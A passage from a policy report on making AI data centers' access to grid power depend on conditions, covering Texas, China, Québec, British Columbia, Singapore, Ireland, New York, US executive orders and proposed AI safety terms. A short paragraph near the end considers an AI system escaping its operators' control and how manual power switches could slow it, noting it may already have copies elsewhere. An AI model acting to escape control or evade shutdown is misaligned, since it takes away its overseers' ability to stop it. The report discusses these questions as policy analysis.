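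An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, prove that it controls the site and show that it can finance the project. It must also describe its backup generators and tell the utility whether it has made a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one.

The law's emergency powers are stronger. If the grid is running out of power, the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), can have large customers with suitable backup generators either switch to them or reduce their demand. Customers that connect after 2025, except some critical facilities, must also be ready for the utility to cut them off when it has to impose blackouts. Texas can therefore interrupt particular retail customers, which FERC said PJM had no authority to do.

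Senate Bill 6 would be a useful template for an AI law because it already combines disclosure with a physical way to disconnect data centers. But its purposes are narrower. Utilities don't have to ask what a data center computes, and ERCOT can't order a shutdown in response to a misbehaving AI model. The law also lets a data center keep running on its own generators, which relieves the grid but would defeat an order meant to stop an AI system.

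### When the state directs the grid

China's government has fewer legal obstacles because it owns the grid companies and plans where industries should go. In 2022 national agencies launched the East Data, West Computing program, which designated eight regional computing hubs and ten data center clusters. The plan was to put work that can tolerate a delay, including much AI training, in western provinces with plentiful energy, and to keep services that need quick responses near the eastern cities.

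Chinese officials can enforce such a plan at several points. A large data center project can't lawfully start construction until it passes an energy review. Local governments control land, and the two main state-owned grid companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, build the connections. In the United States, a company can usually insist on service if its project fits the zoning and it pays for the connection. A Chinese company has much less chance of forcing a grid company to ignore the government's industrial plan.

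Chinese authorities have also tied electricity prices to the chips a data center uses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used foreign ones. The aim was to support domestic chipmakers, whose products need more power for the same work. Still, the policy shows that a government can make electricity terms depend on what a data center contains. American utilities would struggle to justify such terms under present law.

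Provinces compete for investment, so local officials may approve a data center that Beijing would prefer elsewhere. Bitcoin mining survived the 2021 ban, which suggests that power suppliers will also evade national policy when they have electricity to sell. A gigawatt AI site would be much harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine, so Beijing probably has better control over the largest projects than over small ones.

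### Where an AI condition would fit

In the United States, utilities could now add a modest disclosure condition to the application and engineering study. A utility could ask who will operate the site, how many chips it will hold and whether they will work in unison, because the answers help predict demand. It would have to ask similar questions of other large customers whose equipment raised similar concerns. It might not be able to pass the answers to an AI regulator, because companies usually submit such information in confidence. A state could fix this with a short law requiring utilities to share specified records.

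Zoning might allow a little more, because developers often negotiate with local governments. In return for discretionary approval, a county could ask for the name of the final user, an emergency contact or regular inspections of the site's physical security. If it refused a project outright because an AI model was dangerous, the decision would be vulnerable in court, since zoning is supposed to concern land use. County officials would also have no good way to assess the danger.

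Supply contracts are more promising if the government itself sells the power. The New York Power Authority already requires buyers of its electricity to make job and investment commitments, and a legislature could direct it to add security or reporting requirements. A private utility and an AI company could also agree to such terms voluntarily. However, state regulators normally have to approve special contracts, and their legal duties mainly concern rates and reliability. A regulator would probably need explicit authority from the legislature to impose AI safety terms on an unwilling company.

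Environmental permits offer almost nothing beyond records of generators and fuel, because agencies must base their decisions on pollution. Switches that allow remote disconnection would be more useful. Texas and the Southwest Power Pool already require the physical capability, so a new law would mainly need to specify who could order an AI-related shutdown, on what evidence, and whether the order covered on-site generation.

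The October decision suggests that any broad condition on retail electricity in PJM's region would have to come from the states or from Congress. If state laws differed, a company that disliked Ohio's terms could apply in Pennsylvania or Indiana and still connect to the same regional grid. In the market monitor's case, New Jersey's utility regulator argued that leaving oversight to individual states was not enough, because a data center in one state can raise costs and reduce reliability in the others.

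## Governments that ration power among data centers

Several governments now choose which data centers get electricity, based mostly on jobs, price, emissions and who controls the data. The selection criteria in Québec, British Columbia, Singapore and Ireland don't cover the safety of AI models or whether a site will train frontier AI.

These governments ration power in four main ways. In Québec, a minister approves or refuses each large project. British Columbia and Singapore limit the total power available to data centers and make companies compete for it. New York has paused new projects while officials write rules. Ireland connects data centers that bring their own supply.

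| Place | Threshold | Who decides | Main criteria | Power on offer | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Québec | 5 MW | Minister of economy, innovation and energy | Economic, social and environmental benefits per MW | No fixed total | Permits in force, new tariff undecided |
| British Columbia | 10 MW, with a limit of 145 MW per project | BC Hydro, under limits set by the province | Price, data sovereignty, local benefits, environment | 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centers over two years | Winners due in September, apparently still unpublished |
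| New York | 50 MW | Governor | None yet, since agencies have to write them | None for up to a year | Pause in force since July |
| Maine | 20 MW | Legislature | None yet | None for 18 months | Governor vetoed the bill |
| Singapore | Any substantial new data center | Two government agencies | Economic value, energy efficiency, green power | About 80 MW awarded in 2023, at least 200 MW offered since | Four winners in the first round |
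| Ireland | New data centers, with lighter rules for small ones | Energy regulator and grid companies | Location, own generation, renewable supply | No fixed total | Data centers' share of national demand kept rising |

### Québec: a minister picks the projects

Since 2023, anyone who wants 5 MW or more for a data center in Québec has needed the provincial government's permission. Bill 69, a June 2025 law, strengthened the minister's control over who gets power and added reporting duties for large users. *Data centre regulation in Québec*, an article by the Canadian law firm BLG, explains the process.

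The company applies to both the ministry and its electricity supplier, usually Hydro-Québec. Officials compare its project with the others waiting, so applying early gives no advantage. They consider jobs, investment, environmental and social effects, energy efficiency, reuse of waste heat, and whether the site could get some of its energy elsewhere. They judge projects by benefit per megawatt, so a small project can beat a large one.

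The minister can then refuse the project, defer it or approve it provisionally. Provisional approval comes with conditions and a deadline, and the company might have to improve its efficiency or provide financial guarantees. The final authorization can bind the company to project milestones and to particular economic or environmental results.

An AI data center could rank near the top or the bottom of such a comparison, because the minister appears to be free to decide how much each benefit counts. Per megawatt, a data center brings in several times as much investment as an aluminum smelter but employs fewer than half as many people.

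Québec also discourages companies from reserving power they don't use. Since 2025, Hydro-Québec has charged large customers whose highest demand over 12 billing periods is less than 60 percent of what they reserved. A data center that reserved 100 MW but peaked at 40 MW would pay for the 20 MW between its peak and the 60 MW threshold. Several operators have challenged the charge in court, and BLG says the case is still pending.

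### Québec: a regulator sets the price

The Régie de l'énergie, the provincial regulator, sets the price of the power that the minister allocates. Hydro-Québec has asked the regulator to approve a new tariff averaging 13 Canadian cents per kWh for data centers of 5 MW or more. Large industrial customers now pay an average of 6.82 cents, according to Noovo Info's *La hausse des tarifs d'électricité ne devrait pas dissuader les centres* (2026). Crypto miners would pay 19.5 cents.

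Hydro-Québec says it wants to protect its other customers, not to slow the industry. It puts the cost of new supply at about 12 cents per kWh, so at the present rate somebody else has to cover 5.18 cents of every kWh that a new data center uses. The utility expects data centers' peak demand to grow from about 200 MW to about 1,000 MW by 2035. If the additional 800 MW ran constantly, the gap would come to roughly C$363 million a year:

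800 MW × 8,760 hours × C$51.80 per MWh ≈ C$363 million

On December 7, the Régie was still hearing from the industry and had not decided on the tariff, which Hydro-Québec had wanted to start on November 1. BLG expected a decision at the end of the year or early in 2027.

Early in 2026, the provincial government issued two decrees supporting both proposed rate increases. On October 26, Justice Élif Oral of the Québec Superior Court struck down the decrees, ruling that the government may tell the regulator its concerns but can't impose an outcome. BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026) reports that the utility is pursuing the increases anyway. British Columbia's cabinet, by contrast, won the Conifex case because the law let it direct the regulator. Québec's cabinet has a strong legal position when it decides who may connect, but a much weaker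 one when it tries to influence the price.

Witnesses disagreed about what the tariff would do. Alexis Renaud-Bezot, a consultant working for Hydro-Québec, told the Régie that developers now care more about securing enough power than about its price, and that 13 cents would still be competitive with rates in neighboring provinces. *Hausse des tarifs d'Hydro-Québec* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that Gabriel Angeli, who founded the Québec data center company First Block, said the tariff would destroy the industry and that no Québec cloud company could afford it.

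They may both be right, because they have different companies in mind. The increase would add about 4 percent to the annual cost of a site like the one Epoch AI modeled, which is full of expensive AI chips. A local company that hosts websites and business software on cheap servers earns far less from each megawatt-hour. The tariff could therefore drive out small cloud companies while barely affecting the largest AI developers, an odd result for a province that also wants more control over its own data. Even so, Google has asked the Régie to reject the tariff or make an allowance for existing data centers.

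Brady Yauch, a consultant for the industry, wanted the Régie to consider limiting power use at peak times instead. Such limits would reduce the need to expand the grid for a few weeks of extreme weather. They suit Québec, where crypto miners have already cut their use at winter peaks, but they would do less about the cost of energy over the rest of the year.

### British Columbia: companies compete for 400 MW

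In November 2025, British Columbia passed Bill 31, which lets the province limit BC Hydro's duty to serve data centers and plants that make hydrogen for export. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) justifies the limits on the grounds that these industries want a lot of power quickly and offer residents less than mining, oil and gas, or liquefied natural gas would.

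Older industries (mines, sawmills, factories and gas plants) can still join BC Hydro's ordinary queue without competing, as can data centers below 10 MW. The province also exempted data centers that, by February 1, 2026, had signed an agreement for a detailed engineering study or, for smaller connections, paid a design deposit. Everyone else has to enter the competition, and BC Hydro removes those that lose from its queue.

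For the two years from February 2026, BC Hydro can offer up to 300 MW to AI data centers and up to 100 MW to conventional ones. AI projects can also have any power the conventional ones leave unused. The limits for the following year are 150 MW and 50 MW, the same annual rate. BLG's *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* gives the legal definition of an AI data center as one that uses at least 10 percent of its electricity for AI computing, the associated data, or the equipment that supports them.

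Companies first have to qualify by showing that they can pay for the project, offering at least 10 percent more than the standard electricity rate, and agreeing to curtailment without compensation. They also post security of C$25,000 per megawatt (about C$3.6 million for the largest permitted project), which they lose if they withdraw late.

The curtailment requirement is very small. A company must be ready to cut 10 percent of its load for at least 144 hours a year, on 24 hours' notice, which amounts to 0.16 percent of the electricity it could use in a year. Québec's miners, by comparison, had to accept cuts of 95 percent for up to 300 hours. The minimum price is also modest, since a 10 percent premium would raise the total cost of Epoch AI's model site by less than 1 percent. Companies can improve their chances by offering more curtailment or a higher price.

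BC Hydro (2026) then scores the applications that pass:

| Criterion | Weight | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit to BC Hydro | 30% | Cost of service, revenue, curtailment |
| Data sovereignty | 30% | Where the company was formed, foreign control and access, share of the site reserved for sovereign use |
| Economic and community benefits | 20% | Jobs, training, use of old industrial sites, location in struggling regions |
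| First Nations benefits | 10% | Ownership, jobs, contracts, letters of support |
| Environment | 10% | Heat recovery, energy and water efficiency |

Data sovereignty, which here mostly means keeping data out of foreign control, is worth 30 of the 100 points and can decide the result. An American company with full marks on everything else but none for sovereignty would score 70. A Canadian rival with full marks for sovereignty would need only 60 percent of the remaining points to win with 72. An American AI developer could avoid this disadvantage by renting space from a Canadian owner, although it would still lose points if it controlled the site or reserved little of it for Canadian data.

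According to BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026), winning only earns an applicant the right to continue with the usual connection process and doesn't guarantee power. The utility can offer less than the full 400 MW. It planned to notify applicants in mid-September 2026 but does not appear to have announced the winners. It has said it may publish overall results but keep individual bids private, so the public may never learn how much the competition raised the price.

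The rules close a gap exposed by the Conifex case, in which a company relabeled two crypto mines as AI projects. BC Hydro said that a company that bought an existing industrial site with 50 MW and put a data center there would have to compete for power, because the limits also cover changes in how a site uses its electricity. A company could still avoid the competition by building several data centers of just under 10 MW on different sites, at least if it used them to serve users.

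A limit of 145 MW per project rules out the gigawatt campuses that the leading companies are building, but a site of that size could still train a powerful model. With chips like those at Abilene, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

### How other provinces compare

Alberta's grid operator set a larger limit than British Columbia, allowing 1,200 MW of new large loads until 2028. It gave 970 MW to one project and the remaining 230 MW to another. The larger project alone received more than twice what British Columbia is offering its whole data center industry.

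Alberta also lets developers bring their own gas plants. Energeticcity.ca's *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026) describes a proposed 1.4 GW plant in the town of Olds. It also cites a government document in which planned projects total up to 20 GW. British Columbia's 400 MW is 2 percent of that, so most of the companies behind those plans will probably look elsewhere, if they build at all.

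Other provinces are writing their own rules. Ontario did so in the summer of 2026, according to *Four provinces set different rules for data centres* (Friesen, 2026). New Brunswick followed in November with a five-point test, which also applies to projects already under review, according to *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test* (Kervin, 2026). That gives New Brunswick more control than British Columbia kept over its advanced projects, but it is harder on companies that spent money under the old rules.

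### New York and Maine: stopping first

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stops New York State, for up to a year, from issuing permits for new data centers above 50 MW. State regulators must write standards during that time on matters including energy demand, water and environmental effects. Existing data centers can keep operating, and smaller new ones can go ahead.

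The order rests on the governor's executive authority over state permitting. The legislature had passed a moratorium bill, but Hochul's office considered it complex and in need of more work, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The bill would have required large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to Burns's *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (2026). The order took effect at once, but a governor can usually withdraw an order as easily as sign one. Hochul's Republican opponent in that year's election, Bruce Blakeman, wanted to leave the decision to local governments.

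The pause probably stopped little construction at first. New York had not attracted the very largest data centers, although more than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections there. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said the industry's real fear was that the pause would set a precedent for other states. It also reports that legislators in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, and that only the bills in Maine and New York reached a governor.

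Maine nearly imposed a moratorium first. In April 2026 its legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 MW so that a council could study their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill after legislators refused to exempt a project in Jay, a town that has struggled since its mill closed. Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

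A single proposed data center was therefore enough to defeat a statewide rule, because it had a definite site in a town that wanted it. The people who would have gained from the pause were spread across the state, and each would have gained only a little. A government that wants an AI condition to survive this kind of pressure could include a narrow exemption from the start, such as one for projects in towns that have lost a major employer, if those projects accept the same AI terms as everyone else.

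### Singapore: a pause, then a competition

Singapore has very little land and imports nearly all its fuel. In 2019, when data centers used about 7 percent of its electricity, the government stopped approving new ones. It ended the pause in 2022 with a competition for about 60 MW, in which companies had to show that their sites would be unusually efficient and would benefit the economy.

The main test of efficiency was power usage effectiveness, the total electricity a site uses divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. Singapore required a ratio of 1.3 or lower, so a data center with 10 MW of computing equipment could use at most 3 MW for cooling and everything else. More than 20 companies applied. In July 2023 the government chose four and gave them about 80 MW in total, more than it had first offered. The winners were Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership between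 AirTrunk and ByteDance.

Singapore has since made more capacity available on stricter terms. In 2024 it announced at least 300 MW of further capacity. A second competition, which opened in December 2025, offers at least 200 MW but requires companies to get at least half of their power from approved green sources. In the first competition, Singapore chose Microsoft and ByteDance, which both develop AI models, without asking what they would train.

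While Singapore restricted new data centers, companies built them just across the border. The Malaysian state of Johor had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021 and several hundred megawatts within about four years, with much more under construction. Cheap land and power would have drawn some of this construction anyway, but the sites serve many of the same customers over short fiber links. Singapore could accept this because it kept its scarce power and many of its companies could still rent computing nearby, but the policy would have failed if its goal had been to limit AI development.

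### Ireland: bring your own power station

Ireland's grid was under strain in 2021, mostly around Dublin, where companies had clustered their data centers. The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies that before offering a data center a connection, they should consider whether the area was short of capacity, whether the data center could bring generation or storage that matched its demand, and whether it could use less power when asked. In practice, EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, stopped offering new connections in the Dublin area and did not expect to resume until around 2028.

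In December 2025 the regulator replaced this with firmer rules. A large new data center must provide generation or batteries, on site or nearby, that match the capacity it wants from the grid. These must be able to run on demand and sell into the electricity market. They don't have to supply the data center all the time, but they must be available when the grid is short of power. Within six years, the data center must also match 80 percent of its yearly consumption with new renewable electricity from Ireland.

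Ireland's first restriction limited new data center projects much more than it limited electricity use. Data centers used 14 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Companies that already had connections kept using more of the capacity they had been granted, as they were entitled to. A government that starts rationing power for AI today should expect the same delay before electricity use is limited, because the connections it has already granted will support years of growth.

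Ireland's method needs no competition and little political judgment, since any company that meets the rules can apply. But it favors rich companies, and a matching gas plant would add only a few percent to the cost of an AI site. A company that builds one also depends less on the grid, which would weaken any later attempt to govern the company by cutting off its power.

### What the criteria reward

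| Criterion | Québec's permit | British Columbia | Singapore | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs or investment | Yes | 20%, plus some of the First Nations score | Yes | No |
| Higher price | No, the tariff is separate | Part of 30% | No | No |
| Emissions or efficiency | Yes | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Help for the grid | Yes | Part of 30% | No | Yes |
| Data sovereignty | Not a listed factor | 30% | No | No |
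| Model safety | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier training | No | No | No | No |

British Columbia comes closest to asking about AI, but only to decide which of its two limits applies to a project. Under the 10 percent rule, a site that trains frontier models and one that runs a shop's chatbot both count as AI data centers. The data sovereignty score depends on who can control and enter a site, which would matter for protecting a powerful model from theft. However, Canadian control raises the score, even though a Canadian company could have worse security than a foreign one.

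The omission is mostly because the criteria were written by energy ministries and utilities, which were dealing with shortages and bills and have no particular knowledge of AI models. Some politicians want to use data center rules to slow AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a nationwide pause with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, told Politico that the country might need to slow down to understand AI's effects on jobs, privacy and children's mental health, as well as "existential threats." Their proposal has not won over most Democrats in Congress.

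### The case for rationing

A queue is a poor way to allocate scarce power because it favors whoever files first, including speculators who may never build. An AI company might also take power that a mine or a new electric furnace could have used to replace fossil fuel. Governments that compare projects can at least consider which one the public would prefer.

A plain auction would usually give the power to AI companies, because they can pay many times more than anyone else. British Columbia avoided this by exempting its mines and mills from the competition. This political choice favored older industries, and it is defensible if the province values their jobs more than the extra revenue. However, the province can't learn from the competition whether a data center would have been a better use of the power than a mine.

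Rationing also gives a government time. British Columbia's limit of 300 MW over two years lets it see how the first projects turn out before committing more power, which it could rarely take back.

### Favoritism, lost investment and poor targeting

The more freedom officials have to choose who gets power, the easier it is for them to favor friends or fashionable projects. In 2023, Québec's minister used the 5 MW rule to divide 956 MW among 11 industrial projects, including a battery plant for the Swedish company Northvolt. Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025, before the plant could open. This was a problem even without corruption, because the government had committed a large amount of power that others wanted to a project that depended on one company's future.

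British Columbia's published scoring weights make favoritism harder, but BC Hydro's terms let it make decisions "with no requirement to act reasonably or provide reasons." BC Hydro has banned lobbying and appointed an independent lawyer to observe the process. The observer could reassure applicants that BC Hydro treated them fairly, but the public would have more reason for confidence if it could see the scores.

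A region that rations power can lose investment, as Johor's growth suggests, but the loss is smaller than the headline figures imply. Most of the money would go toward computing equipment that Québec and British Columbia would have to import. Data centers using all 400 MW in British Columbia would permanently employ only about 200 people at the staffing rate Firmus expects in Tasmania. The province would lose more if local researchers and companies could not get the computing they needed, which is one argument for reserving capacity for them.

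Opponents of New York's pause also say that it helps China. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, made that objection to a blanket moratorium. The objection is reasonable to some extent for a long national pause, which would reduce American computing capacity unless companies could build quickly abroad. It is much weaker for a single state's rule, because a developer refused in New York would most likely build in Pennsylvania, Ohio or Texas.

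Poor targeting is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to use these rules to govern frontier AI. Québec's threshold covers hosting companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. In British Columbia, a conventional data center of 100 MW could use almost 10 MW for AI without counting as an AI site. With chips like those at Abilene, that much power could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for large developers.

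## Attaching AI safety and security conditions to power

Governments that already choose which data centers get electricity could add AI safety to their criteria. They would need someone able to judge whether a company had complied, and a penalty that still worked once the site was running. The United States came closest to this in January 2025, when it offered AI companies federal land and faster permits in return for security measures and cooperation with model evaluations. A new president revoked the offer six months later, before its first construction deadline. The most workable design is probably for an AI regulator to certify each large site, so that the utility only has to check the certificate.

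### What the January 2025 order required

President Joe Biden signed the order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. Under it, the Defense and Energy departments would each try to find at least three federal sites for frontier AI data centers, lease them to companies through a competition, and aim to have every construction permit issued by the end of 2025. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do and how they would secure the site.

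The order counted a site as a frontier AI data center if it could develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art in performance or training compute. Unlike a fixed threshold in megawatts, this definition would not become obsolete as chips and algorithms improved, but an official would have to judge each case.

Companies that won a site would have had to accept these main terms in their leases or contracts:

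| Subject | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Model evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to help it study and evaluate models at the site |
| Clean power | Obtain enough new clean generation to match the data center's electricity use in every hour |
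| Cost | Pay for the power supply, new lines, environmental reviews, eventual removal of the site, and the market value of the land |
| Investors | Report who financed the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk |
| Government use | Offer models to the government for national security work on terms no worse than market rates |

The security terms were the firmest. The Commerce Department would choose the standards, and the Defense Department had a year to write stricter rules for protecting hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. Because the duties were part of a lease, they would have continued after the data center opened. Companies would have accepted these duties before spending money on the site, as with Norway's waterfall licenses.

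The evaluation term applied to any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, so it would have covered models trained elsewhere and then run or stored there. However, the order set no standard for models to meet and no consequence if the institute found a dangerous ability, so a company could have cooperated fully with the evaluation and then released the model anyway.

Clean power was probably the hardest term to meet quickly. Companies often promise to buy enough clean power to match their electricity use over a whole year, so they can buy extra solar power in summer and run on gas on winter nights. Hourly matching rules this out because clean power has to cover their use in every hour. A 1 GW site that relied on solar panels would need about 14,000 MWh of storage to get through a 14-hour winter night.

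Federal officials attached all these conditions to land and permits because they could not grant a grid connection themselves. The Energy Department would look for spare grid capacity and work with grid companies on the upgrades each site needed. A company that disliked the terms could still build on private land, so the government could impose only conditions that companies would accept in exchange for building sooner.

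### What changed in July

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025. His administration's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) kept the offer of federal land but dropped the terms on model evaluation, clean power and AI security. It covers AI projects that add more than 100 MW of demand or have at least $500 million in committed investment, as well as the factories and power equipment that supply them. Officials can also designate other projects.

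The new order offered more help than the old one, including loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. It also told agencies to exempt more projects from lengthy environmental reviews, and presumed that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would not trigger such a review. Agencies could still negotiate security terms into a particular loan or lease, and leases on military bases remain subject to the military's security needs. But the order doesn't require companies to protect their models or to let anyone test them.

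Biden's order was canceled before January 1, 2026, its target date for starting construction, so nobody learned whether AI companies would have kept to its terms. Executive orders are a risky way to set such conditions because a new president can cancel them quickly, while a data center takes two to three years to build and may run for decades. Terms in a signed lease would probably have been harder to cancel.

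### Faster power in return for security

The strongest argument for offering AI companies faster construction in exchange for better security comes from IFP, which proposed "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW. IFP argues that AI companies are racing each other, so one that spends heavily on security may fall behind. But if a foreign government steals a company's model, much of the harm falls on the public. Making faster permits and help with financing conditional on security would give companies a commercial reason to pay for it.

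IFP would require companies to meet several existing standards, including:

- the highest level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which is meant to resist state-backed hackers;
- the strictest federal security rules for cloud services that hold unclassified data;
- federal standards for secure software and for hardware that processes sensitive information.

IFP concedes that these standards would not fully protect an AI data center against the most capable attackers, so it wants intelligence agencies to help screen staff, track equipment shipments, and test security by trying to break into the sites. It considered Biden's security terms too weak, and it objected to the clean power rule because gas turbines would have to provide much of the power in the near term.

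That objection matters for any condition attached to faster access to power. A security team costs money but can do its work during construction. But a rule that makes a company wait an extra year for an acceptable power plant could cost it between $1.8 billion and $9 billion per gigawatt on the earlier estimates, which might cancel out the benefit of a faster permit.

IFP's main precedent for enforcement is the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories. The Commerce Department can take back money from companies that break the law's security conditions. A deal that offered only speed would have no comparable penalty once the site opened, because the government couldn't take back the time saved. Loans would help because the government could demand early repayment if a company broke the conditions.

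The IFP plan addresses theft more than safety. It would make a model harder to steal, but a developer could still train a dangerous model in a perfectly secure building and then release it.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), also published in July, asked for much of the same help without offering security in return. It predicted that a single frontier training run would use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It recommended using federal sites to avoid state and local zoning, speeding up environmental reviews, and cutting the wait to connect new power plants from 4–6 years to 2–3. Its only cybersecurity requirement would apply to imported grid equipment, which might give foreign hackers hidden access. Anthropic has recommended rules for developers elsewhere but chose not to link them to power.

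Anthropic suggested that, as a last resort, the president could force utilities to connect projects vital to national security. One option is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defense-related orders ahead of others. Another is the Federal Power Act's emergency power, which the energy secretary would have to renew every 90 days.

If the federal government ordered a utility to connect a company, the utility could no longer make that company wait, but the government could attach its own conditions to the order. A connection that needed renewal every 90 days would give officials frequent chances to check compliance. But few companies would want to depend on such a connection for long, because it would be a poor basis for investing $44 billion.

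### Conditions that Congress has considered

Members of Congress have agreed more easily on conditions about money. Hale (2026), in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*, reports that the Ratepayer Protection Act won a vote of 417 to 3 in September. By late November the Senate had also passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill to speed up energy projects, according to Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*.

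That bill would make AI companies pay their own grid costs, as Lavelle (2026) explains in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*. Its opponents fear that it will also accelerate the data center boom. Environmentalists expect it to lead to more gas-powered sites, according to Chow (2026) in *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’ to the AI Data Center*.

The moratorium bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez links construction to AI safety much more directly. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers, and protect the public from higher bills and environmental damage. Under the bill text from Sen. Sanders's office, federal officials would have to review and approve AI products before release.

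The bill's definition of an AI data center could be useful even to people who oppose a moratorium. It covers sites above 20 MW that either can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or use liquid cooling. Frontier AI chips need dense racks and heavy cooling, so this test would probably exclude many of the ordinary web hosts that a simple megawatt threshold would cover. An inspector could also check it without seeing any software.

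Under the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, no company could get power sooner by improving its own safety practices. Even the developer with the best safety record would have to wait for Congress to pass the required laws. The industry as a whole would have a strong reason to support those laws, or to defeat the bill. To limit how much AI development moves abroad, the sponsors would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

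When the Senate bill appeared in March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

### Five conditions a government could attach

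Advocates of governing AI through electricity access have proposed narrower conditions that would let construction continue. Their proposals leave many details open. The table gives a plausible way to enforce each condition.

| Condition | Who would judge compliance | Penalty | Force once the site has power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of use | AI regulator | No connection, or fines for false answers | Weak unless the company must update its answers |
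| Outside verification | Independent auditors whom the regulator supervises | No certificate | Weak unless auditors return |
| Conditional access | AI regulator | A later, smaller or interruptible connection | Strong only if the company wants more power |
| Continuing reports | AI regulator, with spot checks | Fines, or a freeze on expansion | Fairly strong if the regulator enforces it |
| Emergency curtailment | A named public authority, with court review | Loss of power, and prosecution for resisting | Strong only if it covers on-site generation |

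Disclosure would be the easiest condition to introduce. A company asking for a large connection would name the site's owner, operator and main customers, and say whether it planned to train frontier models, run them for users or do ordinary cloud computing. The utility could check that the answers were complete but not that they were true, and a site's power use would not show which kind of computing it did.

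Companies also change their plans after filing the form. Hydro-Québec's rules for crypto miners partly address this. If a customer requested power for another purpose and the utility finds it mining within five years of connection, the customer faces different connection costs. An AI law could similarly impose a large charge on a company that called its site an ordinary cloud data center and then used it for frontier training.

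Outside auditors could check such claims by inspecting the chips, security measures, customer contracts and shutdown equipment. The regulator should assign the auditors, because an auditor chosen and paid by the site owner would have a reason to be lenient. North American grid companies already have to follow cybersecurity standards and accept audits. But those standards protect the grid's own equipment, and an auditor who can check a site's security may not be able to judge whether a model is dangerous.

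Making electricity access conditional gives companies a reason to cooperate with disclosure and audits. Officials could also vary the terms of access instead of only approving or refusing it. A company that met the conditions might move up the queue, receive firm service or get all the megawatts it requested, while one that met only some of them might get interruptible service or a smaller connection. The government has the most leverage before construction, when a year's delay is expensive, and little once the company has all the power it wants.

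Companies would keep reporting changes that matter for safety, such as new chips, a large new customer or more backup generators. The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. An AI version would require more sensitive information, so companies would fight harder to weaken it. They could press for high thresholds, vague categories or exemptions for established firms, any of which could make the reports useless.

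Emergency curtailment would let officials cut a site's power if, for example, a model there was taking part in a cyberattack. Grid operators already disconnect large amounts of demand in a crisis. In February 2021, the Texas grid operator cut about 20,000 MW at the worst point of a winter emergency. It acted on measurements showing that the grid was close to failing, whereas officials in an AI emergency might have only incomplete evidence about which site was responsible.

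Advocates also think physical controls could help against an AI system that escapes its operators' control. A system that could defeat software safeguards might still depend on people for power, cooling and backup fuel. Manual switches would force it to overcome that dependence too, and the extra time this took might let people notice what it was doing. The benefit would be small if the system already had copies elsewhere.

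A shutdown system can become a target. Hackers designed the TRITON malware to interfere with the equipment that shuts down industrial processes when they become dangerous. If a utility could disconnect every large AI site over the internet, an enemy might try to do the same. A switch that staff operate by hand is slower but much harder to attack from abroad.

### A 1 GW application from start to finish

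Suppose a state passes a law that requires a certificate for any new AI data center above 100 MW. A company then applies for 1,000 MW and plans to open five halls of 200 MW each. The utility would need a law like this to refuse the company, because refusing without one could count as undue discrimination.

| Time | Company | AI regulator | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Applies and names the owner, operator and expected tenants | Opens a confidential file | Starts its normal engineering study |
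| Month 6 | Submits its security plan, chip plan and shutdown design | Issues a provisional certificate or lists what must change | Offers a connection date and a cost |
| Month 30 | Finishes the first hall | Inspects the chips and tests the shutdown equipment | Checks the certificate and supplies 200 MW |
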